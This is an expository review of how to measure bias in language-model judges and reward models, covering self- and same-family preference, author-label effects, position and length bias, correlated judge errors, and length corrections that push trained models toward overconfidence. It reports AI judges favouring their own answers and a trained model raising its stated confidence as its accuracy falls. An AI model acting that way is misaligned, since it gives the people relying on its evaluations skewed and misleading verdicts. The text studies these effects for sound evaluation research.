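*Who Judges Matters* used a crossed panel, in which every judge scores answers from every model. Each of its four judges compared answers from all four model families to 194 prompts, with six pairs per prompt and two orders per pair, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. The panel measures same-family preference, not self-preference.

An answer gets 1 point if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if the two orders produce different winners. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers. The support of judge $j$ for family $c$ has three parts:

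$$P_{jc} = 0.5 + u_c + e_{jc}$$

Here $u_c$ is the strength of the family's answers, averaged over the judges, and $e_{jc}$ is any extra support from this judge. The $u$s sum to zero over the four families, and the $e$s sum to zero for each judge and for each family.

These terms show exactly what goes wrong with the single-judge measure described earlier, which compares a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the others:

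$$P_{ff} - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P_{fc} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(u_f + e_{ff})$$

The factor of 4/3 appears because the other three families' terms average $-\frac{1}{3}(u_f + e_{ff})$. The $u_f$ term makes a judge from a strong family look biased.

Awuni and colleagues instead take one family's answers and subtract the other three judges' average support from that of the family's own judge:

$$P_{ff} - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P_{jf} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,e_{ff}$$

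All four judges saw the same answers, so $u_f$ cancels. The table shows both calculations, in percentage points.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Comparing families under one judge | Comparing judges on one family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

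When self-preference was measured by comparing judges instead of families, its correlation with answer strength changed from 0.95 to −0.24. Each family received significantly more support from its own judge than from the others. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

A lift of 6.7 points can arise when each judge raises its own family's win rate by only 5 points, because the lift also includes the support a family loses when the other judges favour their own families. In that case, a family would gain 5 points from its own judge. Under each of the other judges, it would lose 5 points in one of its three comparisons, or 1.7 points on average, so the lift would be 6.7.

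Awuni and colleagues also checked whether answer quality could explain the result. On 248 pairs with an agreed human verdict, adding that verdict to a regression moved the same-family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. But the design almost guarantees that this check would change little. Each pair went to all four judges, so the human verdict is the same whether or not the judge belongs to the family. The design had already removed the effect of any property of the answers that influences all judges equally.

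### Differences between judges that are not favouritism

The calculation assumes that each judge separates strong families from weak ones equally well. If Yi's judge had picked at random, it would have given Yi's answers 50% support. The other judges gave them 42.1%, so the lift would have been about 8 points without any favouritism. The actual figures, 49.7% and a lift of 7.6, are very close to this. Gemma's lift is harder to explain this way, because its own judge gave it more than half the points and the other judges gave it less than half.

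The average over the four families is probably less affected. If a judge's ability to separate the families were proportional to the share of its verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped, differences in ability would account for only about 1 of the 6.7 points. This estimate is rough because a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

Judges from one family may also share legitimate standards. Suppose Gemma's developers train their models to write brief answers and to value brevity. Gemma's judge will support Gemma's answers more than the other judges do, even if it would treat an equally brief Llama answer the same way. Whether this is a bias depends on whether brevity should count, and the panel provides no data on that. Human verdicts on the overall winner do not settle that either, because people can reasonably disagree about how much brevity is worth.

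The size of the effect also depends on which verdicts are included. When the researchers kept only pairs with the same winner in both orders, the average lift rose from 0.067 to 0.211. Pairs whose winner changed with the order count as ties and dilute the lift, so removing them necessarily raises it. With 44.6% of pairs consistent, removing the others evenly would raise the lift to about 0.150. The rest of the increase must come from a change in which pairs and judges remain. Qwen's judge, for example, contributes many more consistent pairs than Gemma's. Because the judges no longer score the same answers, the strength of the answers may not cancel out. Awuni and colleagues warn that 0.211 is neither a corrected estimate nor a bound on the true effect.

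Comparing judges can also measure self-preference itself. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the rating each judge gave its own model with the average rating from the other judges. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. Random mistakes can distort these figures, as they can distort Yi's lift and the DBG score. The comparison also misses any preference the judges share, and the researchers warn that a bias common to most judges becomes part of their consensus.

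### Adding human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, let judges differ in how strictly they mark and how closely they follow quality. They collected answers by nine models to 596 prompts and had three trained people score every answer on up to six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness. The same nine models then acted as judges. Apart from an adjustment for each criterion, the score from judge $j$ is

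$$\text{score} = a_j + m_j H + b_j\,[\text{own answer}] + r_j\,[\text{same family}]$$

where $H$ is the average human score, $a_j$ is the judge's leniency, and $m_j$ is how much its score rises with the human one. Each bracket is 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise, and the family bracket excludes the judge's own answers. In the paper's illustration, $m_j$ is 0.8 and the bonus $b_j$ is 0.25. Of two answers that people score at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

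GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so a difference that small could change the ranking of two leading models.

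This design separates self-preference from same-family preference, but it depends on the human scores. If those scores are noisy, the regression corrects for only part of the difference in quality. Suppose a judge's answers are better by 0.4 and half of the variation in the human scores is noise. With $m_j$ equal to 1, the regression would attribute about 0.2 to quality and the other 0.2 to self-preference. Agreement between the raters was modest on most criteria, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their estimates. They also assume that judges and people share any other preferences, such as one for length. When they added length to the regression, the estimates hardly changed.

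### The same answer, a different stated author

Changing the label is easier than changing the judge. Chae and colleagues told judges that an item was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. They avoided real model names because a name also carries a reputation. In an earlier experiment they describe, the label "Claude" raised scores from all three commercial models used as judges.

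Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Each ingredient was a single sentence describing a character, event, setting or style. The same ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. A judge could not recognise its own phrasing, because the models had written none of the sentences. The models' tastes still differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

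In the first experiment, the judges saw no labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's severity and each selecting model's quality, a crossed comparison like the one between families. Across all ten judges, the bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.181 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23.

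The estimate fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every criterion, at least 81% of these two judges' ratings were one of two neighbouring scores. A judge like this rates weak and strong selections almost alike, so it appears to favour its own if other judges consider them weak. Yi's lift has the same problem.

Two of the judges barely distinguish between items, which is a good reason to exclude them, but the change also shows how much the average depends on the choice of judges. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten and allowed each its own bonus, the average was still 0.181, but its interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The bonuses had a standard deviation of 0.41, so the average could be near zero even if some judges favour themselves and others do the opposite.

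In the second experiment, each judge scored 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one by another model. It scored every selection under both labels, three times each. The average scores were:

| Actual source | Label: "your own" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points, and raised them just as much when it was false. All ten judges scored selections higher under this label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores under "your own" and lower scores under "another language model". GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under "another language model", while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised theirs under "your own".

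The actual source made a difference of just 0.02 points, but this is not evidence that the judges were free of self-preference, because Chae and colleagues had matched the pairs on the judge's own unlabelled scores. If a judge overrated its own selections by half a point, the matching would pair each of them with another model's selection that was really half a point better, and the judge would again score the two equally. The source effect would therefore be near zero whether or not the judge was biased. The researchers use the source effect to check that the matching worked, and their evidence on unlabelled self-preference comes from the first experiment.

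The label effect does not depend on the matching, because the judge scores the same selection under both labels. Economists use the same design to study discrimination in hiring. They send employers equivalent job applications under different names and compare the replies. If they assign the names at random, the applicants' qualifications cannot explain a difference in replies. But a name may suggest an applicant's social class as well as their ethnicity, so it is harder to say what employers infer from it. A judge could likewise take "another language model" to mean a weaker one, so the experiment shows that the label changes the score, but not why.

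The label "your own" does not always raise a judge's scores. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. An older test in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* also had mixed results. When the researchers swapped the author labels on pairs of short news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own. On a second set of news articles, and with Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

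### Recognition and familiarity

Researchers have concentrated on two possible reasons a judge might favour its own unlabelled answers. It may recognise its own writing, or it may prefer text it can easily predict.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested whether models can recognise their own summaries. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. However, models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, followed the same trend. Recognition may cause the preference, but training may also have made the models more decisive both when identifying their own summaries and when choosing the better one. The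 researchers say their experiments do not fully establish the cause.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that judges prefer their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next word. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Using human votes from Chatbot Arena, they compared how judges treated their own answers and other models' answers with the same perplexity. Four of the six judges treated them about equally, which suggests that those judges favoured familiar text whoever wrote it. But only two of those four had shown a clear preference for their own answers. GPT-4 had by far the strongest preference for its own answers, but the researchers could not obtain its perplexities.

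Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both cues on tasks with checkable results in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked judges whether an answer met each criterion on a list. They then calculated how often a judge wrongly passed its own work on criteria it had failed, and divided this by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio above 1 suggests self-preference. The ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs that judges found most predictable, so familiarity probably doesn't fully explain the programming result. The corresponding ratio on a test of following instructions was 0.94, which gives no sign of self-preference.

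Recognition made a larger difference in programming. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. This does not prove that recognition caused the errors, because a judge that assesses a program as correct may be more likely to identify it as its own and would also pass it.

### Changing the cues

Experiments that alter the text give stronger evidence than correlations. When Mahbub and Feng replaced words with synonyms, the judges showed less self-preference and also became worse at recognising their own answers, as expected if judges favour their own answers because they recognise them.

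Results for four other judges fit that account less well. After the replacement, these judges chose the rival's correct answer 3 to 7 points more often, but their accuracy at recognising their own answers fell by only 1 to 3 points. Mistral-Small improved the most, although it had recognised its own answers 8% of the time beforehand. A judge may therefore respond to its own wording even when it does not identify the text as its own.

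Having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer increased the judge's self-preference and made it better at telling which answer was originally its own. Judges may therefore recognise their own answers by the claims as well as the wording.

### Why a smaller coefficient does not prove a cause

Awuni and colleagues also measured familiarity in their crossed panel, by the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. Judges gave tokens (words or parts of words) a typical probability of about 50% in text from their own family and about 25% in text from other families. Without familiarity, the regression gave a same-family coefficient of 0.299, which multiplies the odds of a win by about 1.35. Adding familiarity reduced the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12.

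The regression does not show that familiarity causes 61% of same-family preference. Suppose a company trains all its models to begin with a direct answer. That training will make such openings more predictable to the company's judge and also lead the judge to prefer them. Adding predictability to the regression would then shrink the family coefficient even though predictability itself had no effect on the verdicts, because it indicates which answers follow the company's training.

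A text may also be predictable because it is good. A judge that can answer a question correctly will usually assign the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, and it should prefer the correct answer. Part of the 61% could therefore be a legitimate response to quality as this judge assesses it.

The 61% is also hard to interpret because, in a regression on log-odds, adding a variable that predicts the verdicts can change the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to the other variables. The remaining 39% is no easier to interpret, because 400 characters give only a partial measure of how familiar a whole answer is. Awuni and colleagues therefore describe the 61% as an association. They suggest testing the cause by changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. As with a length rewrite, this experiment would need evidence that the edit had left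 quality unchanged.

### What each design measures

The studies use similar words for different quantities.

| Design | What changes | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed panel | The judge | Extra support from an answer's own family, relative to the other judges |
| Regression on human scores | The answer and its author | Extra score for the judge's own answers at the same human rating |
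| Swapped labels | The stated author | The effect of telling the judge who wrote the answer |
| Synonym replacement | A few words | The judge's response to its own wording, if the edit leaves quality unchanged |
| Adding likelihood to a regression | Nothing in the experiment | How much of the extra support goes together with predictable text |

A judge can show a large effect on one of these measures and none on another. For the eight judges that Chae and colleagues kept, the label "your own" added 0.47 points, while the average bonus for their own unlabelled selections was 0.003. The unlabelled figure is relevant to a ranking that hides the authors' names, and the label effect matters more when a model knows it is reviewing its own draft.

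## What the contrast means for study design

When a study can change one thing alone, such as the order of two answers or the author's name shown with them, it should have the judge compare the same pair with and without the change. Any systematic difference between the verdicts must then come from that change.

This rule also protects tests of other preferences. Soumik tested whether judges prefer answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Initially, the formatted answer always came first, so a preference for formatting would have looked the same as a preference for the first position. Soumik then added pairs in the reverse order, and four of the five judges still strongly favoured the formatted answer on average. Swapping the order could not show whether this preference was a bias, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted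 answer 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

When a study cannot vary a feature alone, as with length and real authorship, researchers should write down the estimand and the assumption it relies on before they collect data. "The judge's length bias" is too vague, because it can refer to different quantities whose values need not agree. One study might estimate how much empty elaboration raises an answer's log-odds of winning, assuming the elaboration leaves quality unchanged. Another might estimate how much more often the judge picks the longer answer than people do, assuming those people have no length bias. Deciding in advance also stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which model it favours. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on which of five judges did the scoring.

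Researchers should pay for a better design or for trusted labels before they pay for more verdicts. More verdicts reduce random error, but they cannot test the assumption that an edit preserved quality or that two judges don't share a preference. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated five judges with known position, length and family biases, then fitted a model that left those biases out. The model's 95% intervals contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts, but only 36% of the time with 10,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong values.

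| | What researchers can assign | What they then measure | What they must assume | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Which answer comes first | The average effect of order on these pairs | Nothing about quality | Repeat queries in the same order to measure noise; compare close and lopsided pairs |
| Length | An edit that adds or removes words | The judge's response to that kind of edit | The edit leaves quality unchanged | Have people compare the versions; add pairs in which the longer answer really is better |
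| Authorship | Which model judges the same answers | Extra support from the author or its family, relative to other judges | The judges follow quality equally closely and differ only in favouritism | Test every judge on pairs with known answers; add judges from other families |
| Authorship label | The author named in the prompt | The effect of naming that author | Nothing about quality | Show the same text under each label and without one |

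Sometimes researchers can remove a feature from both answers instead of varying it. Zhao and colleagues used one model call to strip the citations and source titles from two answers while keeping their content and reasoning, and a second call to compare the results. The judges then picked the more complete answer 96.5–100% of the time. When they had instead been strictly instructed to ignore citations, they had called many of these pairs ties despite the real differences. The method assumes that the first call removes nothing of value. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting both how much bias a correction removes and how many real differences it hides.

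### One study from start to finish

In a hypothetical study, a judge compares models A and B on 200 prompts. Model A writes longer answers and comes from the same model family as the judge.

The researcher first asks for verdicts in both orders. A wins 77% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, which correspond to log-odds of 1.21 and 0.41. Half the difference gives a position bonus of 0.4, and half the sum gives A a lead of 0.8. (This treats the gap as the same on every prompt.) The researcher now knows that order does not explain A's lead, but the lead still has three possible parts:

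$$\delta + c + f = 0.8$$

Here $\delta$ is how much better A really is, $c$ is the bonus the judge gives A for its usual extra length, and $f$ is the bonus it gives A for belonging to the judge's model family.

Next, a rewriting model produces a short and a long version of every answer, matching the usual lengths of B's and A's answers. The judge compares A's long versions with B's short ones, and A's short versions with B's long ones, again in both orders. With the position bonus removed, suppose A wins 69% of the first set and 50% of the second:

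$$\text{A long, B short: } \; \delta + f + c = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{A short, B long: } \; \delta + f - c = 0$$

Half the difference gives $c = 0.4$, and half the sum gives $\delta + f = 0.4$. So half of A's lead seems to come from length, assuming the rewriting changed only length. If shortening A's answers removed useful content, part of the 0.4 is real quality. The rewriting may also have removed some of the wording the judge favours in its own family. The first comparison gives the same lead as the original answers did, which is reassuring, but two changes could have cancelled each other out.

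To separate $\delta$ from $f$, the researcher adds a second judge, which should come from a third family because Liu and colleagues prove that models and judges from only two families cannot separate family preference from quality. Suppose a judge from A's family and a judge from B's family each pick A half the time. The models may be equally good and the judges fair, or A may be better by 1, with A's judge marking its own family down by 1 and B's judge marking its own family up by 1. A judge from a third family would give different verdicts in the two cases.

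The outside judge gives A a lead of 0.1 on the rewritten answers, and the first judge gives it a lead of 0.4. Both judges compare the same answers, as in the crossed panel of *Who Judges Matters*, so the extra 0.3 cannot come from the text alone. If the outside judge is neutral and follows quality as closely as the first, then $\delta = 0.1$ and $f = 0.3$. But it might follow quality only a quarter as closely, and then a real lead of 0.4 would explain both results without any family preference. Pairs in which the better answer is already known would show which judge is better at telling good answers from bad ones.

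Any preference the two judges share still counts as quality. Judges from different companies may have more in common than researchers expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges made mistakes on the same pairs. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models.

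Finally, people compare 40 randomly chosen pairs of the original answers and prefer A in 22 of them, or 55%. The margin of error is about 15 points, so the range is roughly 40–70%. A's win rate with the judge is 69% after correcting for order, 60% after also removing length, and 52% after removing family preference as well, all within that range. If the human rate stayed at 55%, about 160 human labels would be enough to rule out 69% but not to distinguish 60% from 52%.

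Forty labels can be enough for the simpler decision of whether to apply a length correction to a ranking, as in the procedure that Xu and colleagues tested. Here they only rule out a very large lead for A. They also measure something slightly different from what the rewritten pairs measure, because people may credit A's original answers for useful extra content. And they don't show whether the raters themselves have a length bias.

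### Reporting a ranking when the length bonus is unknown

Many researchers will have only the original verdicts, but they can still report how the ranking changes with the assumed length bonus instead of choosing one value for it.

Suppose the same judge also compares models C and D, and the verdicts give apparent qualities of 0.8 for A, 0.5 for C, 0 for B and −0.9 for D. The answers from A and C are one unit longer than B's, and D's are half a unit longer. Subtracting $c$ for each unit of length gives three possible rankings:

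| Length bonus $c$ | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A, C, B, D |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | A, B, C, D |
| Above 0.8 | B, A, C, D |

The researcher then needs a plausible range for $c$. Xu and colleagues' estimates for the 14 judges that could rank the Moon answers run from −0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B. These estimates depend on a prior, but its assumption was nearly true in that case. They are a rough guide at best for other kinds of length, and a researcher who uses them has to choose a unit of length comparable to Xu and colleagues' elaborations.

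Within that range, D is always last and A is always ahead of C. The verdicts do not show whether A or B is best. A report should say so and give the threshold, a length bonus of 0.8, below which A leads B. Readers with better evidence about the judge can then draw their own conclusion. If a rewriting experiment narrowed the range to 0.2–0.6, A would be first throughout, but B and C could still change places.

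The same check applies to A's family bonus. A leads C by 0.3 at equal length. If C comes from another family, that result holds only if the family bonus is below 0.3. A leads B only if the two bonuses add up to less than 0.8. In the worked study they add up to 0.7, so A leads by only 0.1.

### What counts as one observation

The first step of the worked study produced 400 verdicts from only 200 prompts. A's average win rate was 68.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 points if all 400 verdicts were independent, or 2.9 points if the judge always repeats itself and every reversal favours first place. Asking every question five times would seem to cut the error to 1.0 point, but a judge that always repeats itself would add no new information.

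Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for language-model tests. If each prompt supplies $m$ verdicts with a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent verdicts by a factor of

$$1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

The same formula applies when several judges assess the same pair. Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85, so the ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In one example with 100 pairs and 1,000 votes, a test that treated every vote as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. A test that counted pairs gave 1.52. In 28% of samples from the same category of questions as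 this example, the difference was significant only when votes were counted, compared with at most 2% of samples for mathematics.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even greater loss, with nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. Adding more varied judges can make a panel's errors more independent without making its verdicts more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

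A simple remedy is to calculate one result per prompt or use standard errors that group verdicts by prompt. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time when verdicts were grouped and 83–84% of the time when they were treated as independent. The grouped intervals worked because the model also included the biases.

A claim about something broader than prompts needs a larger unit of analysis. Xu and colleagues wanted their results to hold for new sets of answers, so they counted each set once. With only five sets, their test could not produce a p-value below 0.06, however large the effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares 25 judges from eight companies, including seven from one company, and groups them by company because related models may share training data and tendencies. But grouped standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. According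 to *GYROval*, tests that treat 11–20 models as the groups give false positives 8–12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Consequences for training

When a judge supplies training data, the model trained on it learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. Position bias is the easiest of the three biases to remove. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both answer orders, instead of scoring reversals as ties, stops a constant position bonus from favouring either answer and doesn't require a label for which answer is better.

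However, averaging weakens the judge's preference. Liu and colleagues show that when two answers are nearly equal in quality, averaging multiplies the judge's log-odds by about $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is how much more often the judge picks the first answer than the second when the two are equally good. If it picks the first answer 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. A judge that would prefer the better answer 62% of the time without position bias prefers it about 55% of the time after averaging. The judge still favors the better answer, but training that uses the size of the preference gets a weaker signal.

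Ignoring position bias can also make a judge look worse than it is. In one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for how closely its verdicts followed quality, but it rose to 15th when Liu and colleagues included a position bonus, $k$, in the model. Researchers should therefore record the order in which the answers were shown for each verdict, and estimate $k$ before they drop or down-weight a judge.

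Reward models score one answer at a time, so the answers have no order, but the options in a multiple-choice question do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the position of the correct option affected the accuracy of all five reward models they tested. Shuffling the options balances this effect across the training data and, again, requires no quality label.

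Length bias is harder to measure cleanly, as the same study shows. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a short correct answer (171 words) and a long correct answer (477 words), which a model had rewritten from the short one. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

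To remove the length signal, they used the list of numbers a reward model uses to represent an answer just before scoring it. They averaged these lists separately over long and short correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They then subtracted each answer's component along that direction before the model scored the answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the subtraction.

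| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% to 45.8% | 83.7% to 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% to 81.9% | 56.2% to 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% to 84.5% | 71.0% to 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% to 78.9% | 67.5% to 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% to 75.3% | 67.7% to 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the answers were about equally long. Its 83.7% score came from favouring length, so the correction that lowered the score did not make it worse at judging mathematics. A test with only long correct answers would have suggested that the correction had ruined a good model. The developers of the newer models had trained them not to favour length, and the models now penalised it. AllenAI's model preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one 44% of the time. A further length penalty would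 have made this worse, but removing the length signal raised its accuracy by 19 points.

Researchers therefore need to use both short and long correct answers to measure the direction of a length effect before correcting it. Fein and colleagues could do this because mathematical answers can be checked against an outside standard, though they still had to assume that the long versions remained correct. On RewardBench2, a broader test, the correction lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points there, despite its large gains on long mathematical answers. Fein and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, but they allowed for a loss of up to five points.

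Even if a correction works well on a fixed set of answers, that does not show what it will do in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. As they increased the penalty from zero, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty had changed neither, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, which suggests that the model had not simply lost its knowledge.

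The researchers conclude that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. The penalty may also have removed words that helped the model reach the right answer, since it penalizes useful tokens as much as filler. They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because the trained model writes different answers, which the score doesn't measure.

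Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward to train a model, or to select the best of many answers, and then examining the resulting answers. They suggest doing this with at least two starting models and reporting correctness together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence of this kind to show that it had removed the bias without causing other damage.
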